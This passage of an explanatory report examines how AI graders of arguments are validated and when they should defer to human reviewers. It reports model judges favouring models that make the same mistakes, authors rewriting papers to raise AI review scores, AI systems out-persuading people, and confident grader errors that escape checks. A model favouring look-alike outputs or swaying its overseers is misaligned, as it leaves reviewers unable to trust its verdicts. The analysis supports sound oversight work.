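Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, ran into this problem with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases and had it assess each one and predict whether the court had found a violation. The court handles such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with someone's expression and whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

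Three senior law students compared GPT-5.4's assessments with the court's. They rated how fully each assessment covered each step from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) did the same.

| Who is compared | Agreement on comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| The graders with one another | 0.41 |
| The students with one another | 0.09 |
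| Each grader with the students' average | 0.16 to 0.33 |

The first two figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that suits ratings on a scale. The last row gives rank correlations.

Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders are reliable but not valid, because they follow a pattern that models share and people don't. They also report that the graders were too generous about necessity, the last and hardest step. In one Turkish case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, the court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of them for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point. A grader that has the court's judgment can detect that the point is missing, but still has to decide how much the omission matters.

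The figures also fit another explanation, which is that the students' ratings were too noisy to test anyone. An alpha of 0.09 means that they agreed hardly more than chance would predict. Averaging three raters helps, and a standard formula estimates by how much:

$$\text{reliability of the average} = \frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

Even a grader whose scores matched the true quality of every assessment could be expected to correlate with such an average at only about 0.48, the square root of the average's reliability. This calculation is rough because it treats alpha as a correlation, but GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks much better against 0.48 than against a perfect correlation of 1.

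Raina and colleagues defend the students' ratings on the grounds that the ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. They argue that alpha is low because nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little room to agree beyond chance. They are right about alpha, but that doesn't make the ratings a good standard, since two people choosing at random between 4 and 5 would always be within one point of each other.

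The graders may also have agreed more than the students because they gave more zeros. A missing step scores 0, far below the usual 4 or 5, so giving zeros to the same few steps can raise alpha a lot. With the plainest of the three prompts that Raina and colleagues tried, the graders marked about 8% of steps as missing and the students about 4%. On conciseness, where nobody could give a 0, the graders agreed no better than the students (0.08 against 0.11).

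Both explanations are probably partly right, and 22 cases are too few to separate them. The averages are more informative, since all three students and all three graders ranked the three prompts in the same order, with the one written by a legal expert first. The graders were therefore good enough to compare prompts across many cases, but nobody has shown that they were good enough to judge a single assessment, as a high-stakes verdict requires.

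Measured accuracy can be misleading even when the correct answer is known. GPT-5.4 predicted the court's decision correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt. But the court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so predicting a violation every time would have done about as well. The quality of GPT-5.4's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction was right.

### When the human ratings are a weak standard

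Showing that a new measure correlates with an established one is a reasonable way to validate it, provided the established measure is itself valid. A new thermometer, for example, is probably fine if it agrees with a good old one. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out this condition in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* and note that researchers rarely check it for human ratings of text.

SummEval is a popular set of human ratings for summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked language models to score one summary at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed the definitions. One prompt explained poor fluency as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Because the models and the human raters had different tasks, a correlation between their scores is hard to interpret, whether it is high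 or low.

Noise in human ratings usually makes a grader look worse than it is, as in the court study, but it can also make a grader look better. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which uncertain human labels made the correlation look better than it should have. A grader tested against poor ratings may therefore be less accurate than its score suggests.

Some studies account for noise in the ratings. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with paid experts who review economics and social-science papers for The Unjournal, an open evaluation platform. Both the experts and the model gave an uncertainty range with each rating. If an expert places a paper between the 50th and 80th percentiles and the grader puts it at the 75th, it would be odd to count the difference from the expert's midpoint as an error.

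Better human ratings are possible but expensive, since the experts who worked with Cooper and colleagues needed hours of discussion to produce them.

### Mistakes that agreement hides

Because good human ratings are scarce, people may want to check a grader against a second grader. Suppose both graders mark the same 100 essays pass or fail, and each gets 80 right.

| | Grader B right | Grader B wrong |
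|---|---|---|
| **Grader A right** | 74 | 6 |
| **Grader A wrong** | 6 | 14 |

The two graders agree on 88 essays, but on 14 of those they are both wrong. Someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell these *shared errors* from correct answers. If the graders made their mistakes independently, they would both be right on 64 essays and both be wrong on only 4. They would agree less often, on 68 essays, but would share fewer errors.

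A grader can also make the same errors as people. If a fluent but empty essay fools both the human examiner and the grader, a validation study counts the grader's score as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Their starting point is a formula like Cohen's kappa, applied to whether two models are right or wrong on the same questions. In the example above, the graders are both right or both wrong on 88% of essays, and independent graders would be on 68%, so the result is

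$$\frac{0.88 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.63$$

where 0 would mean that the mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts. Goel and colleagues refined the formula so that two models which give different wrong answers count as disagreeing, and so that it takes account of how probable each model considered each answer.

Researchers measured how much the mistakes of 130 models overlapped on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

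Better models can still share fewer mistakes in total. Two graders that are each right 95% of the time can share at most 5 errors in 100, fewer than the 14 in the table. But the second grader becomes less useful as a check, because it catches a smaller fraction of the remaining errors. This trend may not hold for current models or for judgements about arguments, since the study used models from 2024 or earlier and multiple-choice questions, which are very different from philosophy essays or research papers.

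### When one model judges another

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model of the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, where the right answers were known, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

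The judges' favouritism extended beyond models from their own family. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A judge that gets a fact wrong will accept the same error from another model, which can explain the result without any preference for style.

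In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT and Claude models review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Scores from different models correlated at 0.49, but the models' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.15. That low figure counts less against the models than it seems to, because human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at only about 0.14. As in the court study, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves, and agreed with each other much better.

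The AI reviews were also alike in content. The phrase "how does the method handle", followed by some difficulty, appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1%. Some of this similarity comes from using the same prompt for every AI review. Among the reviews that people submitted to the conference, the AI-generated ones were only slightly more alike than the rest.

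To find out whose scores were more useful, Baumann and colleagues compared them with the conference's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted one has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. This favours the human reviewers, but the test is partly circular because the committee used the scores to make its decisions. Most of the papers probably also had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores varies less by chance than a single score.

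These results weaken the evidence from any study that uses a model to compare AI reviews with human ones. King and Worthington used a judge from another developer, which avoids the simplest kind of self-preference, but the judge and the reviewing model could still overlook the same flaws or overrate the same kind of comment.

Model judges are easier to trust when they don't have to evaluate anything. In the AAAI benchmark with planted errors, the judging model only had to check whether a review mentioned an error the researchers already knew about. It could still make mistakes, but it didn't have to decide whether the error mattered.

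Self-preference isn't inevitable. In the court study, GPT-5.5 rated the work of GPT-5.4, its immediate predecessor, and gave it almost the same average rating for comprehensiveness as the students did. Claude Opus 4.7's average rating was about a quarter of a point lower. Researchers can check for this bias quite cheaply by having people rate a random part of the sample.

### Better than whom?

"As good as a human" can mean as good as a leading specialist, a bright amateur, or a tired volunteer reviewer. A grader may outperform the amateur and the volunteer but still be a bad choice for a decision that the specialist would otherwise make.

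*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared GPT-4.1 and human non-experts with expert graders. Trained graders had scored persuasive essays by school students, and biologists with doctorates had scored answers to technical questions in biology. Dev and colleagues treated these expert scores as correct and measured how far GPT-4.1's scores differed from them when it used the experts' rubric. They did the same for three administrative assistants who scored the essays and three research assistants with little training in biology who scored the biology answers.

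On the essays, GPT-4.1's average error was smaller than the non-experts' by 3% of the scale, a statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, it was smaller by 1.5%, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts. A current model might do better, and three people per task are too few to establish how accurate non-experts are in general.

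For an organisation that now pays non-experts to grade essays, this is a good reason to try a grader. But it is little evidence of whether a grader could replace the experts. No grader could have beaten the experts in this study, because their scores were counted as correct. If GPT-4.1 had spotted a flaw that they missed, that would have counted as an error. Dev and colleagues recommend using graders to replace or supplement non-experts, and urge developers to validate graders against experts in the field first.

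The study also shows that agreement between models can be a poor guide to how experts would score real students. Dev and colleagues tried software that automatically rewrites a grader's prompt to improve its accuracy on practice examples. One model wrote the examples, and they kept only those to which a second model gave the intended score. On the real essays, the rewritten prompt raised GPT-4o's average error from 12% of the scale to 33%. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompt had become too closely fitted to the artificial examples.

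At a conference, the proper comparison for a grader is a group of reviewers, because no reviewer decides alone. If three reviewers are each wrong about 30% of papers, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong about 21.6% of papers. A grader that is wrong about 25% is more accurate than any one of these reviewers but less accurate than their majority vote. Running the grader three times and taking the majority result won't help if it makes the same mistakes each time.

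Baumann and colleagues make the same point when they contrast distributed human error with centralised AI error. They exaggerate it a little, since reviewers in one field have read the same papers and often share fashions. Human panels are also far from accurate. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference which found that other reviewers would have decided differently on about half of the accepted papers. A grader doesn't need to be very good to match that, but showing that it does requires comparing it with the panel's decisions rather than with individual scores.

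### When authors write for the grader

Researchers usually validate a grader on texts written for people. Once the grader affects the outcome, authors have a reason to write for the grader, and the accuracy measured in the validation study may no longer apply.

In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, 50 are sound. A careful discussion of limitations appears in 40 of the sound papers and only 10 of the unsound ones, so a grader that relied on this discussion alone would be right about 80 papers. If every author learns this and adds such a discussion, the grader will pass all 100 papers and be right about only 50. The grader hasn't changed, but the discussion no longer separates sound papers from unsound ones.

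Real graders show this effect too, though none is that simple. Baumann and colleagues had models rewrite 60 papers without new experiments, and the AI review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose with almost every combination of models they tried. A 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 just above it, so 0.45 points won't get a bad paper accepted but could decide a borderline one.

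Clearer writing deserves some credit, and a human reviewer might also have given the rewritten papers credit for it. Baumann and colleagues argue that the changes were mainly stylistic, and that many of the more substantial ones were interpretations the experiments didn't support. But they base this on the wording of the new versions, and human scores for both versions would be stronger evidence of whether the papers improved.

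Some authors have tried to sway graders by means that most conferences forbid. Conferences that catch this reject the paper without review. Ordinary rewriting is harder to deal with because the rules generally allow authors to use AI to improve their prose.

Human reviewers have weaknesses too, and authors have always written to please them. But reviewers vary, so a trick that works on one may annoy the next, and authors rarely know who will read their paper. If the same model grades every submission, an author can test drafts on it or a similar model before submitting, and any trick that succeeds will also work for other authors.

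A trial in which the grades have no consequences can't show whether a grader stays accurate when people tailor their writing to it. EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, is showing AI reviews to authors who opted in and asking them how accurate and relevant the reviews are. The AI reviews play no part in the decisions. This is a sensible way to protect authors during a test, but it also leaves them no reason to tailor their papers to the AI reviewer.

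Adding a human reviewer does not fully solve the problem, because models can also write text that persuades people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A specialist with a rubric and a week to read a paper is probably harder to sway than a potential donor, but a reviewer who skims a polished paper late at night may not be, and could easily make the same error as the grader.

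### Before a grader works alone

A study that measures average agreement on old texts is not enough to justify leaving high-stakes verdicts to a grader. The study would need to have all of the following:

- **Human ratings that can bear the weight.** At least two qualified people rate each case independently, without seeing the grader's output, and the study reports how well they agree. If they hardly agree, it needs more raters or a clearer question before it can test a grader.
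- **Some cases with known answers.** Planted errors, or flaws that specialists have confirmed, can expose mistakes that the grader shares with the people who rated the other cases.
- **A count of wrong verdicts.** The study reports how many sound arguments the grader would fail and how many unsound ones it would pass, especially near the pass mark.
- **Enough cases.** If a grader makes no serious error in 300 cases, that shows with 95% confidence only that its rate of serious errors is below about 1%.
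- **A comparison with the process it would replace.** For a journal, this means the editor's decision after several reviews. For an exam, it means trained examiners along with the checks on their marking.
- **Authors who are trying to win.** Some of the test cases should come from people who know that a grader will read them and who gain from a high score.
- **A fixed system.** The results apply to one model with one prompt. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish both, and the organisers should repeat the test whenever either changes.

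## When a grader should hand a case to a person

A grader that passes all of these tests will still get some cases wrong, and its average error rate doesn't show which ones. An organisation can let the grader decide most cases and defer the rest to a reviewer. A sensible deferral rule takes into account how likely the grader and the reviewer each are to be wrong about the case, how serious a mistake would be, and what the review costs.

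### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a review

Machines that can leave a case undecided are much older than language models. Chow (1957) wanted to design the best possible system for reading printed characters. He assigned a penalty to each kind of error and to each rejection, in which the system leaves a character unidentified.

Under Chow's rule, a system should answer only if its best answer has a probability above $1 - c$ of being right, where $c$ is the cost of declining to answer as a share of the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, which requires a probability above 80%. A journal that pays $200 for a review and loses $1,000 from a wrong verdict would have the same $c$.

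Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty to each rejection, whatever happens to the case afterwards. That makes sense if the reviewer is always right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a hypothetical model that screens for skin cancer and is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should classify them itself, despite its low confidence. The paper therefore proposes *learning to defer*, in which the decision to hand over a case also depends on how well the person is likely to do.

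Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for two decision-makers, the second of which costs more to consult. In their work both were models, but the reasoning also applies to a person. Let $p_g$ be the probability that the grader is wrong about this case, $p_h$ the probability that the reviewer is wrong about it, $L$ the loss from a wrong verdict and $R$ the cost of the review. Leaving the case to the grader has an expected cost of $p_g L$. Handing it over costs $p_h L + R$. Handing over is cheaper when

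$$(p_g - p_h) \times L > R$$

Suppose the grader is wrong 8% of the time, the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, and a review costs $200. Review lowers the chance of a mistake by 3 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about $6,700. If a mistake costs $50,000, the expected cost is $4,000 with the grader's verdict and $2,700 with the reviewer's, including the fee. If a mistake costs $2,000, the expected costs are $160 and $300, so the grader should decide.

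The same inequality gives the error probability above which a case should go to the reviewer, which is $p_h + R/L$.

| Loss from a wrong verdict | Hand over if the grader's chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% |
| $5,000 | 9% |
| $10,000 | 7% |
| $100,000 | 5.2% |

Higher stakes lower the threshold towards the reviewer's error rate of 5%, but never below it. If the reviewer is wrong as often as the grader, $p_g - p_h$ is zero and no loss is large enough to justify the fee. If the reviewer is wrong more often, replacing the grader does more harm as the stakes rise. There may be good reasons to want a person to make an important decision, but avoiding mistakes is one of them only if the person is more accurate than the grader on cases of that kind.

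The same rule can also be used to choose among reviewers. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each expert's fee to the expected loss from that expert's mistakes and picks the expert with the lowest total. Suppose a specialist charges $600 and is wrong 2% of the time. With the earlier figures for the grader and the ordinary reviewer, the grader should decide cases worth up to about $6,700, the ordinary reviewer those from there up to about $13,300, and the specialist the rest.

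An organisation with too few reviewers can rank cases by $(p_g - p_h) \times L$. A journal with enough reviewers for only 100 of its 1,000 papers should send them the 100 with the highest values.

### Why a second reader can still help

So far the reviewer has replaced the grader. An organisation can also keep both verdicts and look more closely at cases where they differ. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the grader. These are the figures for yes-or-no verdicts, with the same error rates of 8% and 5%:

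| | Independent mistakes | Reviewer repeats half the grader's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.4% | 4% |
| Only the grader wrong | 7.6% | 4% |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 4.6% | 1% |
| Verdicts differ | 12.2% | 5% |

Shared errors are ten times as common in the right-hand column, although neither the grader nor the reviewer has become less accurate.

When the grader and the reviewer disagree, someone has to settle the case. Suppose a third reader does this for another $200 per case and gets 5% of them wrong. The final error rate is then about 1% if the grader and the reviewer make independent mistakes, and about 4.3% if the reviewer repeats half of the grader's mistakes. Compared with using the grader alone, adding both people saves money when an error costs more than about $3,200 if mistakes are independent, or about $5,600 if they are shared.

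A reviewer who is no more accurate than the grader can therefore still be useful. If each is wrong in 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.64% of cases. Having the reviewer read the cases too could prevent most of the mistakes, even though replacing the grader with the reviewer would gain nothing.

A second grader helps by catching the first one's mistakes, but models often make the same mistakes, so a second model may add less than its accuracy suggests. A reviewer who reads the grader's report first may also repeat more of its mistakes than one who reads only the argument.

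### Estimating the chance of an error in one case

The 8% in these examples is an average over many cases. To apply the rule, an organisation has to distinguish a case where the grader has a 2% chance of being wrong from one where the chance is 30%.

The simplest method is to ask the grader how confident it is. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this in *Trust or Escalate* by having GPT-4-turbo judge which of two chatbot answers was better. They calculated how often a randomly chosen correct verdict came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence unrelated to correctness would score 50%, and GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence scored 55%.

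That model is now old, but newer ones can also be confident and wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose between pairs of answers and give a probability for each choice. It gave a probability of 0.9 or more to between 25% and 41% of its wrong choices, depending on the benchmark. A rule that accepted every verdict at that level would have accepted all of those errors.

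Li and colleagues focused on Jev, a *decision model* that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. A decision model writes no text and only returns a probability for each permitted answer. Jev was less accurate than GPT-6 overall, but only 12% to 21% of its errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or more. A cheaper grader can therefore be better at identifying its own doubtful cases. Li and colleagues also tested a combination on 1,610 pairs, accepting Jev's confident verdicts and sending the rest to GPT-6. This was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. Because GPT-6 took the uncertain cases, the test doesn't show how well a person would have handled them.

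Another method is to run the grader several times and hand over the case if its answers vary. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade short answers to science questions ten times each, using a rubric and a reference answer. If too few runs agreed, the grader deferred.

| Grading scheme | Share graded, loosest to strictest rule | Accuracy on those answers |
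|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 98.2% to 85.6% | 77.4% to 81.1% |
| Five categories | 92.8% to 54% | 59.3% to 64.1% |

In the two-category version, the grader handed over about 13 more answers in every 100 under the strictest rule than under the loosest. These were good cases to hand over, because the grader had been wrong about nearly half of them. But it still got about 16 of the remaining 86 answers wrong, down only from about 22 errors under the loosest rule. The grader makes these other mistakes consistently, so repeating the grading can't reveal them. With five categories, the grader handed over nearly half of the answers under the strictest rule, and more than a third of its remaining grades were still wrong. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024 and a current model would probably make fewer errors, but this method would still miss the consistent ones.

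A different model may reveal some of the consistent errors. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this on passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. The models had to identify, from several options, what the earlier court had held. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these passages.

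The most accurate of the six, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave a wrong holding for 18.4% of all passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, that share fell to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

As in the deferral rule, whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome is. On these figures, requiring agreement is worthwhile once a wrong citation is about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the passages to a person and keeps wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measurement of this ratio in legal research, and argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose the threshold, not the company selling it.

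Sending a case to a person only when models disagree can also miss nearly all of the mistakes that matter most. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 of Jev's confident errors with the verdicts of three language models. Those models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, when about 50% would be expected if their mistakes were independent. The middle verdict of the three matched Jev's in 82 of the 84 cases. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, since a label that four models reject could be wrong. If the labels are right, reviewing only disagreements would have missed almost all of these errors.

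### How *Trust or Escalate* sets a threshold

None of these signals has to be an accurate probability to be useful. An organisation can collect cases that people have already judged, see how often the grader is wrong at each level of confidence, and set the threshold accordingly. Jung and colleagues turned this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. It applies to choosing the better of two texts, and works as follows:

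1. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
2. People judge a sample of cases of the kind that the grader will receive. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
3. The grader estimates its confidence by imitating several people. It sees a few choices made by one human annotator and predicts what that annotator would choose in the new case. It does this for up to five annotators, and the average probability of the more popular choice is its confidence.
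4. The program starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates how often the grader disagrees with people on the cases it would accept, with a margin for the small size of the sample. It stops before that upper estimate exceeds the permitted 10%.
5. If a cheap grader's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger grader with its own threshold. If the last grader is also unsure, the system gives no verdict.

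The margin in step 4 can change which threshold is chosen. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.95 the grader accepts 100 of the sample cases and disagrees with people on 4. The observed disagreement rate is 4% and the upper estimate is about 8%, so the threshold passes. At 0.90 the grader accepts 150 cases and disagrees on 12. The observed rate of 8% would pass on its own, but the upper estimate is about 12%, so the threshold stays at 0.95.

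Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. Across 1,000 random divisions of the data, it met the target in 90.8% of divisions and judged 55.7% of cases. When they used GPT-4-turbo alone and left out the margin, the model judged slightly more cases but met the target in only 47.5% of divisions. On conversations with chatbots, where the target was 85%, the full procedure met it in 91% of divisions and judged 63.2% of cases. The models are old, but the procedure works with any grader, and a better one should judge more cases at the same target.

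### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers how often the grader agrees with the human majority across the cases it accepts. At a target of 90%, a user who accepts 10,000 verdicts may still accept 1,000 that most people would reject. The guarantee doesn't limit the chance of error for any particular author, and the errors could be concentrated in one subject or one group of writers.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the human majority is right, so it doesn't limit the errors that people and the grader share. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a similar procedure for factual questions, where the grader's verdicts can be compared with known answers. Contested arguments usually have no such answers, so agreement with people may be the best available target.

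High-stakes decisions may need a much stricter target. For 99% agreement with the same 10% chance of missing it, the grader would have to accept at least 230 sample cases with no disagreements. Human judges of contested arguments usually agree with one another far less often than that, so there may be no threshold that meets the target.

The proof also assumes that new cases resemble the ones people judged. Jung and colleagues tested a modest violation of this assumption by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The procedure still met its target in at least nine out of ten trials, though at a target of 90% it decided only 31.8% of cases. This is encouraging for a user whose cases change a little, but it is much weaker evidence that the procedure would meet its target after a move from chatbot answers to philosophy papers, or with writers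 who learn what makes the grader confident.

Even when the grader correctly identifies a doubtful case, one reviewer may not settle it. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each chatbot comparison in a sample. People agreed less on the cases the grader declined: on average, 82% sided with the majority, compared with 90% in the cases it accepted. Jitkrittum and colleagues warn that handing over a case wastes effort when the correct answer is itself uncertain, because the second decision-maker may do no better than the first. For such cases a journal might need several reviewers or a clearer question.

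Some doubtful cases may not need a person. In the procedure by Badshah and colleagues, an uncertain grader first searches the web and judges the answer again, and it defers only if it is still unsure. The search should help if the grader lacks a fact, such as the date of a ruling, but not much if the difficulty is deciding how much weight an objection deserves. Badshah and colleagues did not have people review the deferred cases, so their results cover only the verdicts the grader kept.

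### Mistakes that raise no flag

A deferral rule is only as good as its estimate of the grader's chance of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the probabilities it uses are inaccurate.

An overconfident grader can cause large losses. Suppose a grader estimates a 3% chance of error in a group of cases where it is actually wrong 15% of the time. If a reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, a $200 review is worthwhile whenever a wrong grade would lose more than $2,000. But a rule that uses the grader's estimate will never call for a review, however high the stakes, because 3% is below the reviewer's own error rate. A rule that sends only middling ratings to a person would also have missed Claude Opus 4's rating of 0.9 for a worthless critique of the Aunt Dahlia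 argument.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each kind of answer. Deng and colleagues' grader was generally more lenient than people, often accepting partly correct answers as correct. An exam board with a grader like that could require more confidence for a pass than for a fail. Separate thresholds also make sense when wrongly passing an argument does more harm than wrongly failing it.

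Li and colleagues found confidence least useful in conditions that are common when grading arguments. It was worse at identifying Jev's errors when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. All the language models they tested had close to chance accuracy when judging longer prose without a reference text, yet were still confident.

A grader may also need to hand over a case because the argument is unfamiliar. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes declining to judge a case because it is ambiguous from declining because it is novel. An essay that falls on the border between pass and fail is ambiguous. A paper that proves an impossibility theorem is novel to a grader validated only on statistical studies. The grader may give it a confident score because it resembles a weak statistical study, so a separate check has to compare the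 paper with the cases used for validation. Novel cases should go to someone who understands them, since an ordinary reviewer may be as unreliable on them as the grader.

Missing objections are even harder to catch. A grader may be rightly confident in each of the five objections it lists to a paper and still have missed a sixth, so a confidence threshold that withholds doubtful objections won't catch the omission. Even the full reviewing system in the AAAI benchmark missed over a third of the planted errors.

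Comparing two runs of a grader gives a rough estimate of how many valid objections it has missed. Suppose one run finds eight valid objections and another finds six, with four in both lists, for a total of ten. The first run found four of the second run's six, or two-thirds. If the runs search independently and all objections are equally easy to find, the first run has probably found about two-thirds of all the valid objections. That would put the total at about 12, including two that neither run found. Real runs of one grader tend to overlook the same things, so the total is probably higher. Having a reviewer read the paper without the grader's list is a better test.

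### Stakes, novelty, appeals and random audits

Because the grader's confidence can fail in these ways, an organisation may want other triggers for human review that don't depend on it.

| Trigger | Cases that go to a person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Those the grader finds doubtful | Misses confident errors |
| High stakes | Those where a mistake would cost most | Many reviews change nothing |
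| Novelty | Those unlike the validation cases | Misses errors in familiar cases |
| Appeal | Those the author disputes | Misses errors that favour the author |
| Random audit | A random share of all verdicts | Leaves most individual errors in place |

A stakes trigger is easy to apply, since a journal can decide in advance that a person will read every paper that could change medical treatment. It also catches errors the grader makes confidently, if the reviewer is good enough. The drawback is that it can require many reviews. If the grader errs in 8% of cases and the reviewer in 5%, replacing the grader's verdict in 1,000 cases costs $200,000 and prevents a net 30 mistakes, or about $6,700 per mistake, the same as in the original example.

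Appeals can direct reviews much more precisely, because authors often know which passage the grader misread. Suppose a grader fails 500 candidates, 40 of them wrongly, and 100 appeal, including 30 of the 40. The grader was wrong in 8% of all the failures but 30% of the appealed ones. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, a $200 review of an appeal is worthwhile if a wrong decision causes a loss of more than $800. But the ten wrongly failed candidates who didn't appeal get no review, and neither does anyone who passed by mistake.

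Every trigger except the random audit also gives some groups of writers more human review than others. If a grader is less confident about essays by second-language writers, more of those essays will go to human reviewers. Madras and colleagues point out that this is harmful if the reviewers are biased against the group, and recommend judging the fairness and accuracy of the whole system rather than the model alone.

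Random audits are the only trigger in the table that can measure how many errors the others miss. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) shows why an audit must include verdicts that nobody doubts. Two models matched merchants to database records, and the system sent 367 doubtful rows to a review queue. The system also wrongly accepted that another 46 rows had no match, and no confidence threshold would have sent those rows to the queue. Matching merchants is much simpler than judging arguments, but any system that reviews only doubtful cases has the same gap.

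Suppose auditors read 500 of 10,000 accepted verdicts and find 10 errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.7%. The 10,000 verdicts probably contain around 200 errors, of which the auditors have corrected 10. If 2% is too high, the organisation can raise the threshold, use the audited cases to recalibrate it, or stop using the grader for that kind of argument. The auditors should record their own verdicts before they see the grader's.

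Some kinds of cases can be sampled more heavily than others. An exam board that already hears appeals should audit a larger share of passes than of fails, because appeals rarely correct a mark that is too high.

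## What human reviewers add once a grader has reported

The rule for handing over a case used a fixed error rate of 5% for the reviewer. In practice, a reviewer who has read the grader's report may do better or worse than one who hasn't. She may catch the grader's mistakes, but she may also adopt them or overturn correct verdicts.

Suppose the grader is wrong in 8% of cases, and a reviewer checks every verdict. If she corrects a share $c$ of the wrong verdicts and mistakenly overturns a share $f$ of the right ones, the final error rate is

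$$0.08 \times (1 - c) + 0.92 \times f$$

If a grader is wrong in 8% of cases, a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong verdicts and overturns one in twenty of the right ones raises the error rate to 8.6%. To lower it, she has to overturn fewer than about 4.3% of the right verdicts. This limit falls as the grader gets more accurate, to about 1% when the grader is wrong in only 2% of cases.

### Trusting the report too much or too little

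*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of it, in which people either follow wrong advice despite evidence against it or fail to act because the system gave no warning.

Suppose a grader's report on a paper about free buses lists three faulty citations. The reviewer confirms all three, asks for corrections and recommends acceptance. She doesn't look for problems missing from the report, so she doesn't notice that buses account for too few trips for the main conclusion to hold. She would have noticed this if she had read the paper without the report.

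The opposite mistake is neglecting good advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion* or under-reliance. Another reviewer receives a report with twelve points, finds that the first four concern punctuation, and skips the rest. The ninth point, which is correct and undermines the paper, is that the passenger survey had no question about how people used to travel.

A general warning not to trust the grader can reduce automation bias, but it can also lead reviewers to ignore more of the grader's good advice. Reviewers need to tell good advice from bad, which is much harder to teach than suspicion.

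### Experiments published before mid-2023

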